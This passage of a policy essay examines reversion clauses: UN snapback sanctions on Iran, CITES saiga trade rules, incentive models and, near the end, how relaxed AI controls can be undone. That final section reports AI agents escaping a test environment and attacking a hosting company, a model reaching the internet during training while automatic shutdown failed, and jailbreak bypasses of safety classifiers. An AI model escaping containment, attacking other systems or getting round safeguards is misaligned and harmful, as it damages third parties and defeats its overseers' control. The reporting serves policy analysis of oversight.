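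Iran also accused the Europeans of bad faith. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council that the Cairo agreement had met the Europeans' concerns about inspections. He said he had also reached an understanding with his French counterpart two days before the final vote, but that American pressure had blocked it. France's representative said Iran had refused concrete steps, including disclosing the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Outsiders cannot check what the ministers said in private. The Cairo agreement gives little support to Iran's accusation, because the Europeans could not verify within the 30 days that Iran was carrying it out.

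The remaining objection is that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. They kept sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, imposed new ones as late as October 2024, and did too little to protect trade from American sanctions. Russia cited the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which holds that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. European governments said they had kept the sanctions because Iran was not complying. According to Sedehi, the court has repeatedly declined to dismiss claims at the preliminary stage on the ground that the claimant had "unclean hands", but has not ruled out the argument later in a case. Resolution 2231 does not require a complaining state to have kept its own commitments, so the objection depends on general principles of law.

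No court has ruled on the dispute. The European reading fits the resolution's wording better, although the skipped steps give the other side a reasonable case. In practice, the complaint differed from the failed American attempt of 2020 because other institutions acted on it. The Council's president tabled a draft, and the UN Secretariat updated the sanctions committee's website to show that the measures were back. France told the Council in June 2026 that the IAEA was reporting on Iran's obligations under the restored resolutions, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

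### What the old text requires

According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the six restored resolutions ban supplying Iran with listed nuclear and missile goods, exporting arms from Iran, and selling it tanks, combat aircraft, warships or other heavy weapons. They also freeze the assets of listed people and companies and bar some people from travelling. Weaker provisions call on governments, for example, to "exercise vigilance" over Iranian banks or to inspect suspicious cargo. Resolution 1835 was also restored, but it contains no sanctions and only reaffirms earlier texts.

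The restored resolutions require Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, which it had refused to do before the nuclear deal. They did not bring back the deal's own limits, such as the 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment. A reversion restores whatever control came before the relief, which may already have failed.

The text was also out of date. Resolution 1747 lists Qassem Soleimani, a general, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a nuclear scientist, among the people whose assets governments must freeze. Both men were killed in 2020. The sanctions committee can update the lists, but France says Russia and China have prevented it from doing so. Drafters who expect relief to last ten years could require an official to keep the list current so that it is usable if the control returns.

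Polyanskiy also warned that Resolution 2231 has no procedure for lifting the restored sanctions a second time. Even if Iran returned to full compliance, the Council could end them only with a new resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto.

### A committee without a chair and a panel without members

The restored sanctions depend on two bodies. The 1737 Committee, which consists of all 15 Council members, decides who goes on the sanctions list and grants exemptions. A Panel of Experts of up to eight people investigates and reports on violations.

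The committee works by consensus. Its chair proposes a decision, which takes effect if no member objects within ten days. Even a meeting's agenda requires consensus. Russia and China, which deny that the committee exists, can therefore block any decision without using a veto. The committee held no meetings in its first six months or so, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It has no chair of its own, so the country holding the Council's presidency each month fills in.

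By March 2026 the committee had received nine requests to exempt assets from the freeze and had objected to none of them. Each time, Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee, but they apparently did not object to the exemptions, which eased the sanctions. They did object to the committee's draft report to the Council, so the committee had no report to present.

The dispute has spread to other sanctions. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August 2026 the Council still had not agreed on that year's committee chairs, which it usually settles as a package. Russia accused European members of holding the whole Council hostage by insisting that the package include the Iran committee. Denmark blamed the members who refused to accept a chair for that committee.

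The expert panel fared worse and had no members in the year after its return in September 2025. Resolution 1929 created it for one year at a time, so its restored mandate ran only until 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The Secretary-General proposed eight candidates, but appointments require consensus, and Russia and China blocked them. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate for another year.

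| Date | Question before the Security Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the old resolutions terminated | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, too few votes |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal's term by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, too few votes |
| 12 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee's work | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee's work | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
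| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Failed, vetoed by Russia and China |

The three votes of 2026 had the same count, but permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting. The majority could therefore put the committee on the agenda, but it could not renew the panel because that decision is subject to veto.

Resolution 2231 protected the return of the sanctions from a Russian or Chinese veto, but not the panel's renewal or the appointment of its members. The committee survived because it has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes. One more sentence in the 2015 resolution could have kept the panel going for as long as the sanctions applied and let the Secretary-General appoint its members, though Iran, Russia and China might have refused it.

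The American representative said after the veto that the Council had lost its main source of impartial reporting on violations. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) mentions a possible substitute, a monitoring team that would include France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Western governments set up such a team for North Korea after Russia vetoed the UN panel on that country in 2024. A team for Iran could publish evidence, but Russia and China would dismiss it as partisan, and it would have no UN mandate to demand answers from other governments.

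In June 2026 the United States accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters that January. Either transfer would breach the restored resolutions. The accusation comes from a government at war with Iran, and without a panel, no UN body can check it.

### Who applied the sanctions

The European Union restored its own sanctions on 29 September 2025. They go well beyond the UN sanctions and include a ban on importing Iranian crude oil and a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank. The United Kingdom and Japan also reimposed measures, and Turkey froze the assets of people and organisations on the UN list. The United States already had broader sanctions.

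Russia and China refused, and Iran rejects the measures. Most other governments have said little. Sedehi expects many of them to hold back on enforcement, because the split in the Council gives them a legal excuse and the committee cannot act against a government that ignores the sanctions. Support is not firm even within the Council, where Somalia voted against continuing sanctions relief in September 2025 but abstained in the vote on the expert panel a year later.

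Trade figures cannot show how much difference restoring the UN sanctions made. The EU's trade with Iran had already fallen from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019, after the United States reimposed its own sanctions, so Europe had little trade left to cut. China buys most of Iran's exported oil, but the six UN resolutions do not prohibit this, so continued sales are not evidence of a breach. Figures for arms and nuclear goods would be more useful, but that trade is covert, and the panel was responsible for investigating it.

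The war makes the effect of the restored sanctions even harder to measure. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned. Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf countries, and Denmark told the Council in June that the Strait of Hormuz was in effect closed. Any fall in Iranian trade since the attack could be due to the bombing, the closure of the strait or the American campaign against Iran's remaining partners. The five months before the war are too short to show what the UN sanctions added, because many firms had already obeyed the American version for seven years.

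The IAEA lost access to the main sites after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, before the European notice, so the absence of inspectors can't be attributed to the snapback either. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A similar referral in 2006 led to the first UN sanctions, but eight days after this one, Russia and China vetoed the expert panel. The General Assembly, which cannot overturn the veto, debated it on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

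### Deals made during the relief

When a control returns, companies may be partway through contracts that were lawful when they signed them. Paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231 exempts such contracts from the restored sanctions, but only if carrying them out is consistent with the deal, the resolution and the earlier sanctions resolutions.

The last condition removes much of the protection the exemption appears to give. If a restored resolution bans the sale of a valve, a contract to deliver that valve is not consistent with the resolution. On this reading, the paragraph protects a company from punishment for business it did during the relief, but does not let it continue work that the sanctions now prohibit. A more generous reading would let companies finish anything they had lawfully started, but the last condition would then have almost no effect. The drafters could have avoided the ambiguity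 by stating what happens to a half-finished contract.

American sanctions mattered more in practice. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it gave foreign companies 90 or 180 days to wind down their business and exempted almost nothing after that. The French oil company Total, which had signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field, pulled out. Iran Air had ordered 100 Airbus aircraft and received three. An exemption in a UN resolution could not protect either contract from the restored American sanctions.

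CITES takes the opposite approach to Resolution 2231. When a species moves between appendices, the rules in force at the time of export or import apply, whatever the rules were when the owner acquired the specimen. CITES's *Implications of the transfer of a species from one Appendix to another* (2023) states that there is no "pre-Appendix I" treatment for specimens acquired while a species was on Appendix II. The only comparable exemption covers specimens acquired before the treaty first listed the species. A dealer who lawfully stocked up under the looser rule therefore can no longer export that stock commercially when the stricter rule returns, though national law may still allow sales at home.

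The parties have also recommended that export permits expire on the day an Appendix I listing takes effect, but the convention has no rule for goods at sea on that day. According to CITES's *Implications of the transfer of a species from one Appendix to another* (2025), some countries hold the shipment while the two governments consider a retrospective permit, and others accept it if it left port before the change. The document's draft guidance advises the exporting country to settle the matter with the importer as early as possible.

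The saiga annotation would be harsher on exporters in one respect. A change of appendix takes effect 90 days after the conference, which gives dealers time to ship their stock. A stop by the Standing Committee would have no such delay, so a buyer who had paid for horn still in a Kazakh warehouse might be unable to get it out of the country.

The choice of rule affects how much people stockpile. Suppose a trader holds horn worth $10 million abroad and nothing at home, and the control has a 20 per cent chance of returning within a year. Under the CITES rule, keeping the horn for a year is worth 0.8 × $10 million, or $8 million on average, so the trader should export it now. If existing stock is instead exempt, and losing new supply would double its price, keeping the horn is worth (0.8 × $10 million) + (0.2 × $20 million), or $12 million on average. The trader should then buy as much as possible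 before the control returns, which could lead to more saiga being killed.

An exemption for existing stock also requires somebody to prove when each horn was acquired, and smugglers can pass off new horn as old. The CITES rule avoids this problem, but it encourages dealers to export quickly whenever they expect trade to be stopped. The parties have tried to limit a related rush by asking governments to prevent "excessive acquisition" between the vote on an Appendix I listing and the day it takes effect. Longer delays allow more time for this rush. In 2022 the parties delayed new listings by 12 months for some sharks and 24 months for some tropical hardwoods.

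Grandfathering is better for investment. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and would earn $20 million a year for ten years, or $200 million in total, if the looser rule lasted. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the control returns and closes the factory, its expected earnings fall to about $71 million, ignoring interest, and it would not be worth building. At 10 per cent a year they would be about $117 million, which would barely justify the risk. Exempting the factory's contracts would restore the full $200 million, but the factory would then keep running after the control returned, and companies would hurry to sign contracts whenever a complaint looked likely.

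A reasonable compromise would exempt only contracts that the parties had registered before any complaint, for a fixed period and a stated quantity, and would not exempt goods already in stock. That would protect someone who had built a factory without rewarding stockpiling.

### What no vote could restore

The sanctions text came back overnight, but Iran's nuclear programme did not return to its 2016 condition. Iran had since learned to run thousands of advanced centrifuges and to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. Israeli and American strikes destroyed equipment, and Israel killed nuclear scientists in June 2025. The designs and many of the people who understand them have presumably survived, and those people will keep their knowledge even if a resolution forbids them to use it.

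Iran also kept the benefit of the enrichment it had already done. Specialists measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, producing one kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent, the level usually associated with weapons, takes about 193 units if the starting material is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. About 188 of those units go into reaching 60 per cent, so whoever holds Iran's 60 per cent uranium has only about 5 units of work left for each kilogram at 90 per cent. The IAEA's last figure for that stock was 440.9 kilograms, and inspectors have not been able to verify it since June 2025, according to the Associated Press.

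The inspection record is also broken. Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken series of counts, seals and camera footage that lets them check each figure against the one before. France's representative told the Council in September 2025 that Iran's restrictions had already destroyed that continuity for large parts of the programme. The restored resolutions require Iran to let the IAEA verify that enrichment has stopped, but they cannot replace footage that was never recorded. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November 2025, and by June 2026 inspectors had gone more than 11 months without access to the uranium stocks at the bombed sites. If they return, they will have to reconstruct the missing years from Iranian records, purchase data and on-site samples.

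## Whether the threat of reversion keeps conditions met

A reversion clause is meant to persuade cautious governments to loosen a control, and then to make the other side keep to the conditions by threatening to restore it. There is better evidence that such clauses help governments reach agreement than that they change behaviour afterwards.

### Why governments agree to relief they can undo

Suppose a government thinks a downgrade has a 70 per cent chance of going well, which it values at 50, and a 30 per cent chance of going badly, which it values at −200. If the downgrade is permanent, its expected value is (0.7 × 50) − (0.3 × 200), or −25, and the government votes no. If the old control would return in time to cut the loss to 60, the expected value becomes 35 − 18, or 17, and the government votes yes. That yes vote depends on the government believing the reversion clause will work. If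 it expects the clause to work only half the time, the average loss when things go badly is 130, the expected value falls to −4, and it votes no.

Galbraith applies this reasoning to the Security Council, whose decisions are hard to undo. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States could block any easing of the UN sanctions on Iraq. Governments that fear being locked in like this hesitate to approve a measure. A trigger makes approval less risky and gives its holder more say over how others carry out the measure. Galbraith thinks the low threshold for complaints was important to reaching the Iran deal. The UN Security Council (2015) adopted Resolution 2231 by 15 votes to none, so Russia and China voted for a clause that later restored sanctions over their objection.

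Research on trade agreements supports the same argument. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models escape clauses, which let a country suspend a trade concession without breaking the agreement. In the model, two governments first bargain over what a country must give up to use the clause. They then set trade barriers repeatedly, without knowing how much pressure for protection they will face at home. The clause makes their cooperation deeper and more durable. It can also make the first agreement easier to reach, because governments bargain less fiercely over terms they can later adjust.

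Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) tested a random sample of agreements and found that governments use limited durations more often when the future is uncertain. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares exit clauses to insurance policies and cites a sample of 142 treaties in which 60 per cent had an exit clause. However, more than half of the security agreements in that sample had none, so governments do make risky commitments without a way out. These studies show that uncertainty shapes treaty design, but not that a particular treaty would have failed without its exit clause.

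Rosendorff and Milner also find that an escape clause must carry some penalty for the government that uses it. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, they abandon the whole agreement when they are under pressure. Resolution 2231 set no penalty for a complaint, but a complaint by the Europeans would probably have ended a deal they wanted to keep. The United States, which had already left the deal, had much less to lose by complaining in 2020. The deterrent was therefore weakest for the government with the least interest in preserving the deal.

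### When keeping the terms pays

A party that cares only about its own gains and losses will keep to the terms if:

gain from breach < q × r × L

Here q is the chance that somebody detects the breach, r is the chance that reversion then happens and harms the party, and L is what the party would lose. If L is 100, q is 0.8 and r is 0.5, the right-hand side is 40, so the party gains overall only from a breach worth more than 40.

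In this example, raising r would help more than raising q. Perfect monitoring would raise the limit only from 40 to 50, while a certain and effective reversion would raise it to 80. But it is hard to make r large, because a government must complain, others must accept the complaint as valid, and enough of them must enforce the restored control. If the chances of these three steps are 70, 90 and 80 per cent, r is about 0.5. Inspectors can improve q with better equipment, but r depends on what governments decide years later.

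Delay weakens the threat further. Europe complained to the Council six years after inspectors confirmed Iran's first breaches. If a government discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year, a loss of 100 in six years counts as 56 today, and the limit falls from 40 to about 23.

The Iran record fits the inequality, though it is not a clean test. *Snapback Sanctions on Iran* (Rome and Dugit-Gros, 2022) reports that Iran was within its nuclear limits when the United States left the deal in May 2018. The returning American sanctions then removed most of the relief. Davenport told Just Security that they ended nearly all the business with Iran that the deal had permitted. Iran now had much less to lose, and it began exceeding its limits in 2019. But Iran also breached the limits to pressure the Europeans, so its gain from breach probably rose as L fell.

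By 2022 the threat of renewed UN sanctions added little pressure on Iran. Rome and Dugit-Gros expected the return of those sanctions to have only a marginal economic effect, because American sanctions already went much further. Even a high chance of reversion would have done little to keep the conditions met if Iran had already learned to live with the sanctions that would return.

### A penalty too large for small breaches

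Under Resolution 2231, the only penalty for a breach of any size was the return of all six earlier resolutions. Iran's first breaches were small. In July 2019 its uranium stock went slightly over the cap, and it began enriching to about 4.5 per cent instead of 3.67. Few governments would end a whole agreement over breaches this small, and Iran then went much further.

Galbraith expected in 2015 that governments would rarely use triggers like this one, because a state that acts alone suffers politically, the side effects can be bad, and officials may simply prefer the status quo. For example, she suggests that if a trigger ended a UN authorisation to use force after 60 days, the countries fighting might escalate sharply to finish in time. Rome and the French diplomat Dugit-Gros, who was writing in a personal capacity, called snapback the "emergency stop button" for nuclear talks and advised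 keeping it as a last resort.

Supporters of a single severe penalty can answer that it is meant for severe breaches, and that governments had milder responses available. Paragraph 36 of the deal let a participant with an unresolved complaint stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". The Europeans did something similar when they kept sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, but this didn't bring Iran back within its limits. Inspectors never reported a stock of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The larger threat may have restrained Iran from going that far, but fear of an Israeli or American attack would explain the restraint at least as well.

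### Iran's threat to leave

The party facing reversion can make its own threat. Paragraph 13 of the UN Security Council's resolution records Iran's warning that it would stop meeting its commitments if even some of the old sanctions returned. Paragraph 26 of the deal records a similar warning about American sanctions. Iran's warning made European governments more reluctant to complain, which lowers r in the inequality.

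Iran later escalated its threats, and by July 2025 it was considering leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans it from acquiring nuclear weapons, if the Europeans triggered snapback (Berendsen, *The Iran Snapback Mechanism*, 2025). Leaving would also end Iran's older inspection agreement with the IAEA, which does not depend on the 2015 deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Iranian officials said they would still not build weapons, but inspectors would have had no right to check.

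The Europeans went ahead anyway, and Iran did not leave the treaty in the year that followed. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to Iranian state media (PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)), and were still debating withdrawal in mid-November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). The delay suggests that the threat was partly a bluff, or at least that leaving has drawbacks for Iran too. If Iran does leave, it will be hard to tell how much snapback contributed, because the United States and Israel have bombed the country twice since June 2025.

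Iran's threat to stop complying with the deal also weakened over time. In 2019 the Europeans still had working inspections and most of the deal's limits to protect. By August 2025 Iran had abandoned so much that it had little left to withdraw. The counter-threat is therefore strongest against an early complaint, when a reversion could do the most good.

Iran's behaviour during the 30 days is the best evidence that the threat had some effect. According to the Europeans, Iran had not met their terms for an extension when they complained, but twelve days later it signed the Cairo agreement on inspections. Rome and Dugit-Gros had warned in 2022 that starting the 30 days as a bargaining tactic would probably end Iran's remaining interest in a deal. That was too pessimistic about the first two weeks, but the agreement was too vague to satisfy the Europeans, and Iran withdrew from it once the sanctions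 had returned.

Drafters can reduce the problem by putting the monitor's access in a separate agreement that survives a reversion. Iran's older inspection agreement did this to some extent, but Iran still suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes of June 2025.

### Relief that banks do not trust

Companies may stay away from a market that could close again. Large European banks were wary of Iran even while the nuclear deal was working, partly because American authorities had fined BNP Paribas nearly $9 billion in 2014 for breaking sanctions on Iran, Sudan and Cuba. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank complained that his country had gained almost nothing from the deal, because it still had trouble using the international banking system.

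This caution weakens both the relief and the threat of reversion, because a party that gains less business from the relief has less to lose. If doubts about the future cut the value of relief from 100 to 60, the limit in the inequality falls from 40 to 24. Helfer describes a related problem for governments, which have less reason to invest in complying with a treaty if they fear their partners will leave.

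The EU's trade with Iran still more than doubled between 2015 and 2017, even though any of several governments could have started snapback at any time. But exporting goods is less risky than building a factory, because an exporter can stop within months. The trade figures are therefore weak evidence about long-term investment, which Iran also wanted. Fear of snapback is also hard to separate from fear of American sanctions, which seem to have worried the banks more.

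Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends, which reassures investors. Exempting registered contracts from a reversion would have much the same effect, but it would weaken the threat. If a protected factory keeps paying wages and taxes in the country that broke the terms, that country loses less from a reversion. Suppose that protection raises the value of relief from 60 to 100 by attracting investors, but half of the 100 is then safe from reversion. L is now 50, and the limit falls from 24 to 20. The country is better off but has slightly less reason to comply.

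### Governments that break their side

Iran's main complaint about the deal is that the United States abandoned it while Iran was complying. Under paragraph 26, the American administration was to refrain from reimposing the sanctions it had lifted, within the limits of the President's and Congress's powers. President Trump objected to the deal's terms, including its expiry dates and its omission of missiles, and reimposed the sanctions without using the UN snapback mechanism. Stricter conditions for triggering snapback would therefore not have protected Iran, because most of the valuable relief came from American law and an American president could withdraw it alone.

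A threat works only if keeping the terms protects the relief. If the relief has a chance w of disappearing whatever the party does, a breach puts at risk only the relief that would otherwise have survived, and the limit becomes q × r × (1 − w) × L. With the earlier numbers, the limit falls from 40 to 20 when w is 0.5, and to zero when the party is certain to lose the relief anyway.

Iran had two remedies, but neither could restore its lost trade. It started the deal's dispute process against the Europeans in July 2020, though the process was later suspended, and it claimed a right under paragraph 36 to reduce its own commitments. Iran also accuses the Europeans of breaking the deal. They answer that they stayed in it and tried for years to save it, including in negotiations from April 2021 to February 2022. They say Iran refused two viable proposals later in 2022.

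Galbraith would set higher thresholds for most future triggers, which would make bad-faith complaints harder. But higher thresholds would not stop a government from withdrawing its own relief outside the treaty, as the United States did, and no clause in the deal could have forced Washington to keep buying and lending. Judging by the Iran deal, this objection is the hardest to answer. Drafters can at best avoid relying on one government for most of the relief, or state in advance which commitments the other side may drop if that government leaves.

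### Returning controls in steps

A smaller penalty may deter small breaches better than a large one, because governments are more willing to impose it. The table keeps q at 0.8, and the other values in it are invented but plausible.

| Breach | Gain from breach | Penalty (L) | Chance it happens and bites (r) | q × r × L | Does breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with only full reversion available | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 8 | Yes |
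| Small, with a partial reversion available | 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 12.8 | No |
| Large, with full reversion available | 35 | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | No |

A penalty one-fifth as severe as full reversion deters small breaches because governments are eight times as likely to impose it effectively. Full reversion remains available for large breaches.

The theory of trade agreements offers some support for this. Rosendorff and Milner cite work by Downs and Rocke showing that limited periods of punishment can sustain cooperation, although the agreements they sustain are less ambitious. World trade rules also use measured penalties. A country that invokes the traditional escape clause must compensate the affected exporters or accept retaliation of equivalent value, and then returns to the ordinary rules.

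There is much less evidence from treaty controls. The CITES committee can halt part of a trade, but it appears never to have used that power. Among these cases, the closest to a stepped reversion came in April 1995, when the Security Council renewed Yugoslavia's limited relief but tightened the rules on what flights and ferries could carry. Nobody can say whether the tightening changed Yugoslavia's behaviour, because the Dayton agreement replaced the arrangement a few months later.

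Resolution 2231 allows some help to Iran even after a reversion. Under paragraphs 21 and 24, governments may still help Iran to rebuild the Arak reactor to a safer design, convert part of its Fordow enrichment plant to make stable isotopes, and export enriched uranium above 300 kilograms in exchange for natural uranium. This was sensible drafting, because punishing Iran for having too much enriched uranium should not stop other countries from taking it away.

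A government can also breach its commitments in steps, which makes it harder for the other parties to justify full reversion. Iran cut back its commitments in five stages between May 2019 and January 2020, each too small to justify ending the deal. A partial reversion would have let the Europeans respond in proportion, though Iran had already said that it would treat even a partial return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. A stepped clause would work better if both sides agreed beforehand that a limited breach permits only a limited response.

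### Conditions that the party does not control

This assumes that the party decides whether the condition holds. Under an outside condition, the threat influences the party only as far as the party's own efforts change the chance of failure. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that poaching elsewhere breaks the condition for an export permission worth 100, and the exporter could lower that to 28 per cent by paying for patrols in a neighbouring country. Even if reversion is certain once the condition fails, the patrols are worth only 2 to the exporter. It won't pay 3 for them, even if the neighbour's herd would benefit by much more. If four exporters share the permission equally, the patrols are worth only 0.5 to each, and each would prefer the others to pay.

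An outside condition can also weaken the conduct conditions. If the outside condition has a 60 per cent chance of failing and ending the trade, then w is 0.6, and the limit for a breach of the exporter's own duties falls from 40 to 16. An exporter that expects to lose its permission soon has less reason to keep honest records and more reason to sell quickly.

Under an outside condition, then, reversion works mainly as insurance. It can limit the damage to the Mongolian saiga herd if the Standing Committee acts in time and accepts that the clause covers that herd, but it gives Kazakhstan little reason to protect those animals. If governments want Kazakhstan to protect them, they should make paying for patrols in Mongolia a separate condition of the trade, because Kazakhstan can choose whether to pay.

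## Which relaxations of AI controls can be undone

Restoring the old rule limits damage only if it also takes away what the looser rule allowed. If the CITES Standing Committee stops the saiga trade, the unsold horn stays in Kazakhstan, though nobody can get back the horn already sold. AI controls vary much more in how far their relaxation can be undone. A developer can halt a training run in under a minute, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied.

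The table ranks five relaxations from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| What the looser rule allows | What reversion requires | How fast it can work | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer stops the job and locks away the partly trained model | Seconds to hours | Saved copies, and anything the model did outside its test environment |
| Public access to a hosted model | The developer switches off access | Hours | Answers and code that users already have |
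| Chip exports | Sellers stop shipping, and buyers return or switch off their chips | Days for new sales, years for chips already sold | Working chips and the models trained on them |
| Published weights | Every holder deletes every copy | Never complete | The model and all modified versions |
| Published methods | Everyone who learned the method forgets it | Impossible | Knowledge that also improves later models |

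The ranking assumes that developers keep their files secure. If a thief copies a model, switching off the developer's own copy achieves little.

### Training runs

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers train models in data centres they own or rent, so undoing a permission to train means stopping the training run.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the attack the company stopped its most advanced models from running on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It checked each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement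 learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades were not enough. In September another model got onto the internet during training. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (dates from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

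OpenAI already had a rule that should have ended the September run sooner. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. As in the Iran snapback, the activity stops unless somebody can justify continuing it. But this default depends on a working way to stop the activity. The system in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and also halts it if the system itself goes down.

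A stopped training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so a mistaken stop mainly causes delay. That makes training a good candidate for a conditional downgrade. But the ability to stop a run is expensive to maintain. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and OpenAI pays this whether or not anything goes wrong. Stopping a run also does not undo the harm to a company that the model has already attacked.

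Both pauses were voluntary. OpenAI ran the monitoring and decided when to stop and when the work was safe to resume. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No outside body had the authority to test either company's judgement.

### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on the developer's or its cloud partners' servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can widen access in stages and withdraw it later.

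In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the change had taken less than three months.

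The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Selected partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

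This downgrade had a precondition. Anthropic had said what would have to be true before it released the model widely, but it did not name any failure that would make it restrict access again.

Three days later, on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

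Anthropic withdrew access quickly, but much more broadly than the order required. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. A developer that wants to avoid this has to build a way to cut off only some users before it needs one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

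Whether the safeguards had failed is disputed. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. It also says that recalling widely used products over such narrow bypasses would halt almost all new releases if regulators did it across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its complaint about the process is persuasive, because the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and a company needs those details to fix the problem.

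The government restored access in steps, approving Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models for testing and to report serious jailbreaks faster. The looser rule therefore returned on stricter terms, which neither the saiga annotation nor Resolution 2231 provides for.

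Users kept whatever they had obtained in the first three days. For most people that was ordinary code and text, but a working method of attack would have remained useful after the shutdown. A competitor could also have trained its own model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic uses classifiers to try to detect this, because it cannot remove a capability that has been copied into another company's weights.

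Hosted access also lets the developer restore controls in steps. If the safeguards against hacking fail, the developer can route all hacking questions to a weaker model and leave everything else running. Governments would probably be more willing to order that than a full shutdown, for the same reason they hesitated to restore every sanction on Iran over a small breach.

### Exported chips

A government can stop new chip exports within days. It has much less power over the chips already abroad.

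In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the main supplier, designed a modified chip, the H800, that fell within the limits, and sold it legally until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. It published the model's weights in December 2024, more than a year after the rules changed. The tighter rules could not recover the chips already sold, and the published weights are even harder to recall.

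The US government also reversed course on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia then made for China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that H20 sales to China required a licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. By August the government was granting licences. These reversals show that export permissions are easy to change in both directions, but that each period of looser rules leaves more chips abroad.

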